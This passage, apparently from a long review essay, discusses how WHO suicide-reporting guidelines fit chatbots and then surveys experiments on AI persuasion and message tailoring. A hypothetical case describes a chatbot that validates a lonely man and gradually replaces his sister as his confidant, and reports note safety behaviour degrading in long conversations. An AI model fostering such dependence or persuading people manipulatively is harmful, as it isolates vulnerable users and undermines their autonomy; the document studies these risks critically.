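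A ban on any mention of methods would go too far, though, because a chatbot can hardly encourage a person to put lethal means out of reach without mentioning them. Belur and colleagues explain that restricting access to such means can prevent an attempt or delay it long enough for someone to intervene.

WHO's rule on suicide notes was written for reporters who might quote one, and it does not cover a user who asks a chatbot to help write one. Refusing fits the rule's purpose, but a chatbot that only refused would ignore the sign that the user may be suicidal.

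The rule against presenting suicide as a solution also applies to conversation. It restricts what a reporter writes in a newspaper, but a chatbot can break it by agreeing with something the user says. A user may say, for example, that everybody would be better off without them. The chatbot can accept that the person is in pain without accepting that conclusion.

The rule against blaming a suicide on one cause fits conversation less well, because it is meant to protect other readers with the same problem. If a user wants to die because their partner has left, a lecture on the many causes of suicide is a bad answer, but the chatbot could ask what else has been going on. It makes sense for the chatbot to follow WHO's advice to avoid the phrase "committed suicide", but correcting a user who says it would be tactless.

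Rules about front pages, headlines and photographs have no real equivalent in a text chat. The rule against repetition could do harm if developers applied it literally, because the chatbot would change the subject whenever someone kept returning to suicidal thoughts. WHO says that talking about suicide does not encourage it, and that talking openly can give a person other options or time to reconsider.

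A chatbot can follow the rule about telling people where to find help better than a newspaper can. WHO warns against long lists of services, and a chatbot can ask where the user lives and suggest one or two suitable ones. But the user can reply that nobody answered or that the call made things worse. Giving the same number again would then follow the rule but be of little use.

Recovery stories could also suit conversation, since a chatbot can choose one about somebody like the user. WHO recommends showing a variety of people so that more readers see someone like themselves. It also warns against making these people seem heroic, because readers in crisis may feel they could never do the same. But a chatbot has no recovery of its own to describe, and inventing one would be deceptive. The trials tested prepared stories, so they don't show whether a chatbot's retelling would work as well.

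WHO's guidelines come closest to addressing conversation in their advice on interviewing bereaved people and those who have been suicidal, both of whom may be at risk. WHO advises reporters to protect interviewees' privacy, warn them about the effects of publicity and, where possible, show them the article before publication. The advice doesn't cover what to say if an interviewee is thinking about suicide during the interview, which is the guidance most important for a chatbot.

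### When every reply follows the rules

In a hypothetical case, a man tells a chatbot every night for a month that his family would be happier without him. The chatbot never mentions a method or calls suicide a solution, and it always ends with a helpline number. But it also agrees that his family doesn't understand him, and tells him he can always talk to it instead. By the end of the month, he has stopped confiding in his sister.

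Each reply could get full marks on a scale like TEMPOS. The harm comes from the sequence, as the chatbot gradually replaces somebody who could have visited him. An editor reading one reply at a time would probably miss it. A newspaper can also do harm through repeated coverage, but its editors don't learn from each reader whether the coverage is making that person worse. The chatbot had a month of evidence and could have asked about the sister.

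Scoring whole conversations would help, but raters would need new criteria. They would have to judge whether the chatbot noticed a disclosure, whether it asked about immediate danger, and whether the person ended up more or less willing to talk to other people. This is more like judging tone than checking whether a method is mentioned, so raters may well find it harder to agree.

### #chatsafe

The closest existing guidelines are #chatsafe, which the Australian youth mental health organisation Orygen developed to help young people talk about suicide on social media. *Developing Language and Image Use Guidance for Communicating About Suicide* describes them as an extension of media guidelines to other types of public communication. They cover posts about one's own suicidal thoughts, posts about people who have died, and responses to someone who may be suicidal. In the last case, the young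 person is writing to someone in particular, and the right reply depends on what that person has said.

Even so, #chatsafe doesn't transfer directly to chatbots. It treats the person responding as a friend with limits, who may need to involve an adult or emergency services and look after their own wellbeing. A chatbot doesn't get tired, so a user can more easily come to rely on it alone, and it can't check on someone in person. Guidelines for chatbots would need to specify when and how to involve another person. This raises privacy questions that a friend can often settle because they know the family.

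### Rules written for chatbots

Lawmakers have concentrated on detecting risk and referring people to help. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner to the user. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, publish details of it, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Since November 2025, New York has required a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services.

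Both laws require chatbots to follow one of WHO's rules, pointing people to help, in response to what the user says. They cover much less of the rest of the conversation. SB 243 also requires operators to report how they prohibit chatbot responses about suicidal thoughts or actions. A cautious company could comply by making its chatbot give a helpline number and refuse to continue. That would reduce the risk of a harmful reply, but it could cut someone off just after they had disclosed suicidal thoughts for the first time.

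In November 2025 the American Psychological Association advised people not to rely on general chatbots for psychotherapy and called for more research. OpenAI's published rules say that its models must not encourage or enable self-harm and should offer support and crisis resources. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. For example, a chatbot might give a helpline number when a user first mentions suicide but break the rules many messages later.

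Developers do test compliance. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately to over 98 per cent of single messages that indicated a clear risk, but in only 86 per cent of longer test conversations. The two tests used different scenarios, so length may not explain the whole gap. Like most studies of media guidelines, both tests measured the quality of the text, not what happened to people who read it.

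The laws won't fill this gap by themselves. From July 2027, companies must tell California how many crisis referrals their chatbots made in the previous year. A higher number could mean that more users were in distress, that detection had improved, or that chatbots were raising more false alarms. It would not show how many people contacted the crisis service or whether fewer died.

Chatbot companies could learn more than newspapers can about which responses help, because they could randomly assign users to one of two protocols that clinicians consider safe. One might give a crisis line number immediately, and the other might first ask what kind of help the person wants. A week later, researchers could ask consenting users whether they had contacted anyone and how they felt. Deaths would probably still be too rare to compare between the two groups.

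## Conversations compared with fixed messages in experiments

Researchers have already compared conversations with fixed messages in randomised experiments on persuasion, where they can measure opinions and intentions within minutes. Some participants talk with an AI system, and others read a text that argues for the same thing.

The results seem to conflict. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations changed political opinions much more than short messages did. Conversation had a smaller advantage in Costello and colleagues' work on conspiracy theories. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots and official health information on parents, and found that the official information did at least as well.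 (HPV is a virus that can cause cervical and other cancers.) *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) and *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found no clear difference between conversations and fixed messages on immigration and schools.

| Experiment | Participants | Topic | Fixed text | Tailored? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
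| Hackenburg and colleagues | UK adults, in studies of 29,560 and 19,812 people | Political issues | 200-word AI message | To the issue | Conversation ahead by 2.9 and 3.6 points |
| Costello and colleagues, second study | 903 US adults who believed a conspiracy theory | Their own theory | One AI message | To the person's theory and reasons | Message had 79% of the conversation's effect |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 1,297 parents in the US, UK and Canada | HPV vaccination | Official material, 589–680 words | To the country | d = 0.53 for the material, 0.48 and 0.33 for two chatbots |
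| Argyle and colleagues | 1,862 and 1,819 US adults | Immigration; politics in schools | One AI message | One version no, one to the person's background | No clear difference |
| Walter, second experiment | 838 US adults | Immigration | List of ten arguments | No | No significant difference |
| Alavi and colleagues | 43 people, mostly aged 18 to 34 | Recycling; public transport | Essay with five arguments and five facts | No | Chat ahead on the topic's importance, not on belief or intention |

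### How much a conversation adds

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three online experiments with 76,977 people and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 0–100 scale, and then a model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. They had to take at least two turns and could take up to ten, and they averaged seven turns over nine minutes. In two of the experiments, some people instead read a 200-word message by the same model. The conversation moved opinions by 2.94 points more than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and by 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5.

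Hackenburg and colleagues also report these gaps as 41 and 52 per cent of the message's effect, so we can calculate the effects themselves. The 2.94-point gap implies that the message moved people by 2.94 ÷ 0.41, or 7.2 points, and the conversation by 10.1. For GPT-4.5, the same calculation gives 6.9 points for the message and 10.5 for the conversation. A text that takes about a minute to read therefore had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation.

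Costello and colleagues' second study used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. Participants first explained their theory and rated their belief in a model-written statement of it. Then 336 discussed the theory with the AI, 364 read one message from it, and 203 talked with it about something else. Compared with this third group, the control, the conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points and the single message by 10.3. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23 per cent finished below it after the conversation, 17 per cent after the message and under 2 per cent in the control group.

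Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79 per cent of the conversation's effect, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the model's assumptions) from 58 to 101. This is numerically consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' results. Their "41 per cent more persuasive" is how much larger the conversation's effect was than the message's, while Costello and colleagues give the message's effect as a percentage of the conversation's. On that second measure, Hackenburg and colleagues' messages had 71 and 66 per cent of the conversation's effect, and both figures are inside Costello and colleagues' interval.

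The two comparisons used different fixed texts. Costello and colleagues' single message was already a reply to the reader's own reasons. The political comparison set a nine-minute exchange against a 200-word text, so it measures the combined effect of every difference between them.

Conversation's advantage over the message in Costello and colleagues' study is also uncertain. It was 2.8 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 5.7. The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 4.6 points, so it could easily have missed a real gap of two or three points. Some of the advantage may also come from higher dropout in the conversation group. Counting the dropouts as unmoved raises the message's effect to 82 per cent of the conversation's.

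### Taking the conversation apart

In their first study, Costello and colleagues tested what makes these conversations work by changing one feature at a time, a method called ablation. They recruited 3,988 Americans but excluded nearly half for not describing a conspiracy theory. After other exclusions, 1,290 remained. GPT-4 acted as the persuader and sent three messages in each conversation. The standard version had 333 participants, and each of the seven variants had between 127 and 164.

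| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants told they were in a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rated their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
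| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

The two variants before the no-facts version checked how belief was measured. In the standard version, people rated a statement that often included their own evidence for the theory, so a lower rating could have meant that they doubted the evidence but still believed the theory. Belief fell just as much when the statement left the evidence out.

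Only the no-facts version did clearly worse. The AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91 per cent of these conversations, its first message asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Persuasion may not explain all of the 3.8-point fall in belief, since this study had no control group, and belief fell by 1.4 points in the second study's control group.

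This result shows that a back-and-forth exchange does little without arguments. But the instruction removed facts, sources, reasoning and rebuttal all at once, and an AI that cannot use reasons cannot answer an objection properly, so the result leaves open whether responsiveness helps when there are arguments.

Argyle and colleagues unintentionally ran a similar test. One of their chatbots used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. It asked questions and reflected on the answers, but its instructions ruled out new arguments. They expected it to be the most persuasive of their four treatments, but it was often the least persuasive, and on immigration it had no significant effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a prompt based on deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen at length and exchange personal stories, was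 less persuasive than one that simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

Each of the other ablations had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss of six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect, so they could have missed smaller losses. Telling people about the AI's aim reduced the fall in belief by an estimated 1.8 points, with an interval from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. The warning may therefore have done nothing or removed half of the effect. Costello and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 97 per cent that each version, apart from the no-facts one, kept at least half of the standard effect. None of these features is essential, but any of them could contribute a few points to the effect.

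The brevity result is the most useful for comparing conversations with texts. The brief AI wrote 588 words per conversation, compared with 1,226 for the standard version. The interval for the difference between them ran from 1.5 points worse for the brief AI to 6.9 points better, so halving the length probably reduced its effect very little.

### When the text does as well

Sehgal and colleagues' trial studied parents whose child was old enough for the HPV vaccine but had not, or might not have, received it. At the start, the parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100 on average. About a week later, one group got no message and another read material from their national health agency. The other two groups talked with chatbots based on GPT-4o, which had been given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One chatbot used the model's normal style,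 and the other kept to three sentences per message. Parents who read the material or used a chatbot had to do so for at least three minutes.

Compared with no message, the official material raised parents' intentions by d = 0.53 (interval 0.36 to 0.70), the normal chatbot by 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65), and the brief chatbot by 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49). The intervals overlap, so the order may be due to chance. Still, the chatbots' supposed advantages, tailoring and interactivity, produced no visible gain over the official material. This may be partly because the conversations were rather one-sided, with parents typing 63 words on average while the normal chatbot wrote 821 and the brief one 373.

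After 45 days, only the official material still had a significant effect, of 0.17. This does not establish that the effects of reading last longer than those of talking, because a significant result and a non-significant one can be very close together, and the trial recruited fewer parents than planned. Oddly, the brief chatbot had the smallest effect at first but still had a significant one at 15 days, while the normal chatbot did not. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, so conversations can have lasting effects. None of the HPV treatments increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated.

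Argyle and colleagues compared conversations and texts more directly. In May 2024, GPT-4 argued against people's existing views on immigration or on how far teachers should bring politics into the classroom. Some people read a generic message, some read one tailored to their age, religion, party and other details, and others had a six-turn conversation with an AI that had the same details. The researchers then reduced each message, and the AI's side of each conversation, to a one-sentence summary and compared the summaries by computer. The core arguments were much the same in every format.

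The treatments that worked moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points out of 100, and the conversation with direct arguments did no better than the generic message. Of the two, only the conversation used the background details, which confounds the comparison, but those details should have helped it. The conversation also showed no clear gain over the microtargeted message, which is a cleaner comparison.

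In Walter's second experiment, the aim was to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale on whether the US should admit fewer immigrants. One group talked with GPT-4o and another with a human, who earned a dollar for succeeding. A third group read ten arguments, five for each side, and both types of persuader had the same list. All three groups moved towards the middle, and the readers moved furthest, but no pair of groups differed significantly. (The paper gives the sample as 838, although its three groups add up to 847.)

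Walter had no untreated group in this experiment. Because the study excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, some people would probably have drifted towards it on a second rating even without treatment. This drift affects all three formats, so it does not bias the comparison between them, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If much of the movement was drift, the real effects were small and there was little difference to detect.

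### Effects on more than the opinion

People felt better about the conversations than about the fixed messages. Walter's participants enjoyed the AI conversation more than the text and thought it dealt better with their own concerns. Parents in the study by Sehgal and colleagues found the normal chatbot more empathetic than the official material. Neither advantage made the conversations more persuasive. In Walter's data, people who said they had learned something, or who trusted the source, moved further towards the middle. Enjoyment made no difference once Walter controlled for learning and trust.

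Alavi and colleagues found that 11 of the 14 people in the chat group (79 per cent) said recycling or public transport mattered more to them afterwards than before, compared with 4 of the 14 in the essay group (29 per cent). In each group, 29 per cent said they were more likely to act. People judged their own change at the end of the session, so those who had enjoyed the chat may have overstated it. The chat group also remembered more facts the next day, 2.9 out of 5 compared with 2.1, but this difference was not significant.

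A conversation may affect how people see their opponents even when it changes their main opinion no more than a text does. In Walter's experiment, only the AI conversation made people significantly more likely to say that those who disagreed with them on immigration shared their moral values. The rise was about 3 points out of 100. Argyle and colleagues found that people became more willing to see their opponents as reasonable after conversations about schools, but not after messages about schools or after any treatment about immigration. The AI often argued for tolerance in the conversations about schools, so its arguments may explain the result better than the format does. These studies measured many outcomes, so a few differences would appear by chance, but the pattern is worth testing again.

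### Comparisons that change more than the format

Campaign advertisements are a natural benchmark for political chatbots because parties already spend heavily on them. Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) had AI models argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections and found larger effects than video advertisements usually have. Chen, Kalla, Le and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had been exposed to them.

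Comparing chatbots with advertisements helps a campaign decide how to spend its money, but it provides only weak evidence about interactivity because the two differ in many other ways. An advertisement may last 30 seconds and use pictures and music, while a chatbot exchanges text for several minutes. They also make different arguments, and viewers know from experience what an advertisement is trying to do. Lin and colleagues took their benchmark from earlier research on advertisements, so the participants and elections differed as well. Costello and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues' chatbots became much less persuasive in Canada and Poland when they could not use factual claims. Some of the chatbots' advantage over advertisements may therefore come from information that would not fit in a short advertisement.

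*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found no significant difference between interactive and one-shot formats, but it has a similar problem. Each of its twelve results measures the AI's lead over human persuaders, not over a text. If conversation made AI and humans more persuasive by the same amount, that lead would stay the same and the meta-analysis would find no difference between the formats.

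When the meta-analysis also adjusted for topic and AI model, one-shot messages did worse than conversations by 0.49 (interval 0.22 to 0.77). That would be a large advantage for conversation, but twelve results are too few to separate so many factors. Claude models appeared only in conversations and GPT-3 models only in one-shot messages. GPT-4 appeared in both, but its one-shot messages were about health and its conversations were about politics. The paper warns that this statistical model may fit chance patterns in the data.

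### Why the results differ

Time is probably part of the explanation. Conversation had its largest advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where it lasted about nine times as long as reading the message would take. The advantage disappeared when Sehgal and colleagues set the same three-minute minimum for everyone. They describe another American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions to get the HPV vaccine more than an official brochure did, but parents also spent much longer with the chatbot.

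Researchers should equalise the time if they want to know whether responsiveness itself persuades people, because otherwise the conversation has more time to persuade them. But holding people's attention may be one of the things a conversation does well. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could have stopped after two turns without losing their fixed fee, but they carried on for seven. Parents in the HPV trial spent 69 seconds longer with the normal chatbot than with the official material. Equalising time removes this advantage, which a chatbot would have outside the experiment.

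A longer exchange also has room for more content, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more checkable claims tended to persuade more. Length alone is unlikely to be the reason, since Costello and colleagues' brief AI persuaded as well as the standard one. But even the brief AI wrote nearly three times as many words as Hackenburg and colleagues' 200-word message. Extra text may add little beyond a certain length, and the message may have been shorter than that.

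The quality and source of the fixed text also matter. Health agencies wrote the HPV material for the public, and parents may trust an agency more than a chatbot, so that trial compared two sources as well as two formats. A hurried leaflet from an unknown group might have done worse than the same chatbots.

Tailoring probably helps most when people's reasons are unusual. A general leaflet on conspiracy theories would miss many of the claims that Costello and colleagues' participants made, while the single tailored message could address them. On immigration, a generic text can cover most of the common arguments. Fitting the text to a person's background is less promising. Argyle and colleagues found that it made no clear difference, and no method of personalisation added more than one point in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

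The topic also affects how easily an experiment can detect an advantage for conversation. Argyle and colleagues argued against people's existing views on divisive subjects, and their texts moved attitudes by only about 3 points. If conversation added the same 41 to 52 per cent as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the gain would be between 1.2 and 1.6 points. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points, so their result rules out a gain of 3 points on those topics but not one of 41 to 52 per cent.

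Dropout cannot explain the largest advantage for conversation. About 3.5 per cent of participants left Hackenburg and colleagues' first study after random assignment. Even if everyone who left the conversations would have been unmoved, the effect of conversation would fall only from 10.1 points to about 9.7, still well above the fixed message's 7.2.

In the HPV trial, dropout may have made the chatbots look better than they were. Of the 648 parents assigned to a chatbot, 72 started the session but left without giving a final rating, compared with 9 of the 325 assigned to the official material. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing ratings from what they knew about each parent. If the parents who left were harder to persuade than estimated, the published figures overstate how well the chatbots did relative to the official material.

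The researchers who tried hardest to equalise the content haven't settled the question either. Walter's AI had the same ten arguments as the text, but half of its conversations used four or fewer of them. Alavi and colleagues made sure everyone saw the same five facts, but with 14 people per group, they could have missed even a large difference in belief.

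## Tailoring: fitting the message to the person

A common fear about persuasive chatbots is that a model with enough personal data about someone could find the words to persuade them. How well this works depends on what the model tailors its message to.

Suppose a clinic wants a 68-year-old woman to have a flu jab because it would lower her risk of serious illness. In trait tailoring, the clinic fits this argument to facts such as her age, party or personality, so it writes that flu is more dangerous for people over 65. In reason tailoring, the clinic fits the argument to something she has already said. She once wrote on a form that the jab gives people flu, so the clinic explains that the injected vaccine can't do that and will make serious illness less likely. In reply-by-reply tailoring, a chatbot changes the argument each time she answers. When she says she felt awful for two days after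 her last jab, it replies that this is a common reaction and much milder than the illness the jab helps to prevent.

Only tailoring a message to each reply requires a conversation. A letter can be tailored to a person's traits, such as age, or to reasons they gave beforehand on a form, if the sender has that information. If conversation's influence comes from these two kinds of tailoring, then letters sent from a good mailing list have much the same influence.

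### Age, party and personality

Some of the best-known evidence for trait tailoring comes from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). In one study, people compared two iPhone ads written by an OpenAI model, one for an extravert and one for a quiet, reserved person. The more extraverted people were, the more they preferred the ad for an extravert. Matz and colleagues tested 33 such effects across several products and causes, and 20 were significant.

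Most of these tests compared an ad that suited the reader with one that suited somebody else. They can't show whether a tailored ad beats an ordinary one, because the mismatched ad may be worse than an ordinary one. Matz and colleagues acknowledge this, and their final study added generic ads. They invited back 297 people whose personalities they already knew and had ChatGPT write an ad for each person's most pronounced trait. Based on the first ad each person saw, people shown a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome would pay $117 more than people shown a generic one, though the interval only just excludes zero. There was no clear difference for Nike trainers. In the paper's printed examples, all three tailored Rome ads are longer than the generic one, so they may also have been better ads for reasons other than fit.

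These studies measured how people rated the ads and how much they said they would pay. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also used ratings, and found that people considered real political ads from Facebook more persuasive if the text matched their personality. Ratings can be a misleading guide to behavior. In the experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a charity chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy, but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

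In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested 200-word messages that GPT-4 wrote on four political issues. Some messages used the reader's real attributes, such as age and party, some used false ones, and some were generic. Compared with a control group, the correctly tailored messages moved opinions by 4.83 points on average, the generic ones by 6.20 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between the correctly tailored and generic messages could be due to chance, but the generic messages clearly beat the wrongly tailored ones. Messages that used nine attributes did no better than messages that used one.

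The results on NATO, one of the four issues, suggest how both papers could be right. Correctly tailored messages moved opinions by 5.62 points and wrongly tailored ones by only 0.96, but the generic message moved them by 8.37. If Hackenburg and Margetts had compared only matched and mismatched messages, as Matz and colleagues mostly did, they would have reported a large benefit from tailoring on this issue, even though the tailored messages persuaded people less than the generic one.

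Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best case for a policy may depend little on who is reading it. GPT-4 may also misrepresent what particular groups believe, or reduce everyone in a group to its most common view. A young Democrat may be put off by a message written for the typical young Democrat. Still, Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier work by Tappin and colleagues in which microtargeted messages had a clear advantage over untargeted ones, though only on some issues.

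### Personal facts in a live debate

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants debate a person or GPT-4 live for about ten minutes. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human without them in 64.4 per cent of the cases where the two differed.

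That comparison changes the opponent as well as the information. To isolate the effect of the six facts, we have to compare GPT-4 with them to GPT-4 without them. The paper originally called this difference significant, but Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. GPT-4's odds of persuading were 48.7 per cent higher with the facts, but the interval ran from 2.9 per cent lower to 127.6 per cent higher (p = 0.07). With only 150 debates per condition, the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to more than double the odds. The same facts gave human opponents no detectable benefit.

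*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a similar sequence of findings in Lin and colleagues' election experiments. In three experiments, the chatbots fitted their answers to the political preferences people had given, and a later analysis of the conversations identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. But when a fourth experiment included a group whose chatbot did not personalise, the groups did not differ significantly. Only a comparison group can rule out the possibility that a persuader personalises most with people who talk freely, and that such people are easier to persuade anyway.

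So far, tailoring messages to people's traits has shown no reliable advantage over a good generic message in studies that measure opinions, and Argyle and colleagues found the same with their microtargeted texts. A modest benefit is still possible, and seems more likely for products that people choose to suit their personality, such as a weekend away, than for opinions on issues such as sanctions against China.

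### Reasons given in advance

In their much larger political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tailored messages to more than people's traits. Before the conversation, all participants wrote down the reasons for their opinion. In the first experiment, the personalised models received those reasons and the person's initial rating, but no demographic details.

The later experiments added nine more details, including age, party and trust in AI. In one method, Hackenburg and colleagues trained models on conversations that contained this information. In another, a separate scoring model used it to choose, from 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn, the one it predicted would persuade that person most. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points across all the methods (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. That average gain was less than a twentieth of the 9.4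 points that the average conversation moved people.

This is strong evidence that giving a chatbot information about its user adds little to its ability to change political opinions. It is much weaker evidence about whether knowing a person's reasons for their opinion helps to change it. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the 0.43 points from conversations alone, and in a conversation people can say what they think. A model that started without the written reasons could learn them within a turn or two, so the experiment measured the benefit of having them from the start. A leaflet writer can't ask readers for their reasons, and might gain far more from the same information.

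Evidence from fixed messages is mixed. Costello and colleagues' single message, which answered each reader's own reasons, worked well, but no group read a generic message, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from tailoring and how much from good arguments. In the HPV trial, having each parent's main reason gave the chatbots no visible advantage over the official material, though a health agency has had years to learn what worries parents.

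### Tailoring once and tailoring again

Health researchers were testing tailored messages long before chatbots could write them. A typical programme asks people about their habits, motives and confidence, then assembles advice from their answers. *A Systematic Review of Randomized Controlled Trials* describes this as a way to mimic personal counselling at low cost. Much of this advice is closer to reason tailoring than to trait tailoring, because it depends on what people think about exercise or smoking as well as on their age or sex.

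*Does tailoring matter?* (2007) pooled 57 studies of tailored print, with 58,454 participants, and found a correlation of 0.074 between tailoring and healthier behaviour. This is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.15, which would put the average person who got tailored material ahead of about 56 per cent of the comparison group. The effect is small, but behaviour is harder to shift than a rating. The effect also varied with the type of comparison group, so 0.074 does not measure the benefit of fit alone.

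These programmes also allow a rough test of whether it helps to keep adjusting the advice. Static tailoring assesses people once and bases all later advice on those answers. Dynamic tailoring assesses them again before each new round of advice. If responsiveness matters, dynamic tailoring should work better.

Reviews disagree on whether dynamic tailoring works better than static tailoring. Krebs and colleagues found that it did, according to *Development of a Fully Automated, Web-Based, Tailored Intervention Promoting Regular Physical Activity*. They also found that programmes did better when they contacted people several times. Dynamic tailoring requires repeated contact, so some of its apparent advantage may come from the reminders. Lustria and colleagues, who reviewed web-based programmes, found no advantage for dynamic tailoring. *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum*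 attributes this to the harder tasks that dynamic programmes took on. These programmes more often served people with chronic illnesses, who had complicated routines to change. They also followed people for longer, and effects tend to fade over time.

Both reviews compared separate studies with one another, so differences in patients, diseases and follow-up could hide a real benefit or create a false one. Dynamic tailoring is also slow compared with a chat. *Systematic review of dynamically tailored eHealth interventions* defines it as requiring only repeated assessments over time, so a programme that sent a new questionnaire every month would count. Someone who found the March advice useless might have to wait until April to say so, but could tell a chatbot within a minute.

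### When the model remembers earlier chats

Many chatbots now keep notes on past conversations, so they can use what a person said last week. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested this at Google DeepMind. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing relationships with a language model. In one group, the model received summaries of the earlier sessions. In another, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire. In the control group, it started afresh each day.

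People noticed the personalisation, but it changed little else. They felt no closer to a model that remembered them than to one that did not. To test whether memory made people more likely to accept bad suggestions, Akbulut and colleagues ended the study by having the AI propose unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. The memory group accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the control group, but slightly more of the plausible ones (d = 0.17). The difference on plausible ideas may be a fluke, because it was one of many exploratory comparisons made without correcting for multiple testing.

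After the first session, both personalised groups reported following the advice less than the control group did (d = −0.35 for memory and −0.41 for the questionnaire). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a stranger who seems to know them, but this can't explain the memory group's result, because that group's model had nothing to remember on the first day. As they also note, the model had the same instructions on how to personalise as the questionnaire group's model, and these may have made its advice worse.

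The models in this trial gave advice and had no position to argue for, so the trial does not measure persuasion directly. The control model could also use everything people said within a session, so the comparison shows what extra information adds to an already responsive conversation, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

### Were the wrong things personalised?

These results are some evidence against the argument that conversation is dangerous because it is personal. If personal data made a model much more persuasive, trials with tens of thousands of people should have found an effect of more than half a point. Defenders of the argument can answer that researchers personalised the wrong things.

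Teeny and Matz made one version of this reply in a letter about Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, arguing that simple demographics were bound to fail and that tailoring needs richer psychological characteristics, such as personality or moral values. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts called this claim puzzling, since decades of research link party, race, age and gender to political attitudes. Campaigns can also get these facts, but they rarely have a voter's personality scores. Hackenburg and Margetts had also measured changes in attitude, which several of the studies cited against them had not.

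Hackenburg and Margetts have the stronger argument here. Teeny and Matz may be right that personality matters more than age, but they need an experiment in which personality-matched messages change more minds than good generic ones. Matz and colleagues' Rome ads come closest, but they changed what people said they would pay for a holiday.

A better version of the reply is that traits of any kind only help us guess at a person's reasons. Knowing that the woman in the flu example is 68 helps us guess some of her likely objections, but it won't tell us that she thinks the jab causes flu. Once she has said so, her age hardly matters. On this view, we should expect tailoring to traits to have small effects, because a message persuades by addressing the reasons a person has stated.

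Yazan and colleagues' own experiment helps separate the effect of relevance from the effect of seeming relevant. They told 407 people that experts had advised a fictional city to set money aside for the risks of a planned flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. Every version of the assistant made the same arguments, but some explained them with analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies. These analogies made the assistant less persuasive when its tone was neutral, and so did greetings, praise and emojis when used without the analogies. With both, the assistant was about as persuasive as the plain version, which had neither.

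Yazan and colleagues cite a classification by Hawkins and colleagues that distinguishes contextualisation from content matching. Contextualisation puts a message in a familiar setting without changing the argument, such as describing flood barriers to a nurse in terms of hospital wards. Content matching addresses whatever is holding that particular person back. The flood experiment tested only contextualisation. People had no earlier views about an invented city, so there were no existing reasons to address.

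Testing whether a message persuades more when it answers a person's own reasons would take a different experiment. Researchers could ask people for their view on an issue and their main reason for it, then randomly give each person one of three messages. One would answer that person's own reason, one would answer someone else's, and one would cover the most common reasons. The same model would write all three, with the same length and number of factual claims. If relevance is what persuades people, the message answering their own reason should be the most persuasive, and its advantage should be largest among people whose reasons are unusual. If people mainly respond to the quantity of good argument, the three should be about equally persuasive.

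A second round could isolate the effect of reply-by-reply tailoring. Participants would write down any remaining objection to the message. Half would get an answer to that objection, and half would get a further argument of equal length that the model had written beforehand. Any difference between the groups would come from responding to the new objection.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Costello and colleagues had about 350 people per group and could reliably detect a gap of 4.6 points. Detecting a gap half that size as reliably would take four times as many people, or about 1,400 per group.

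### Weaknesses that no advertiser could buy

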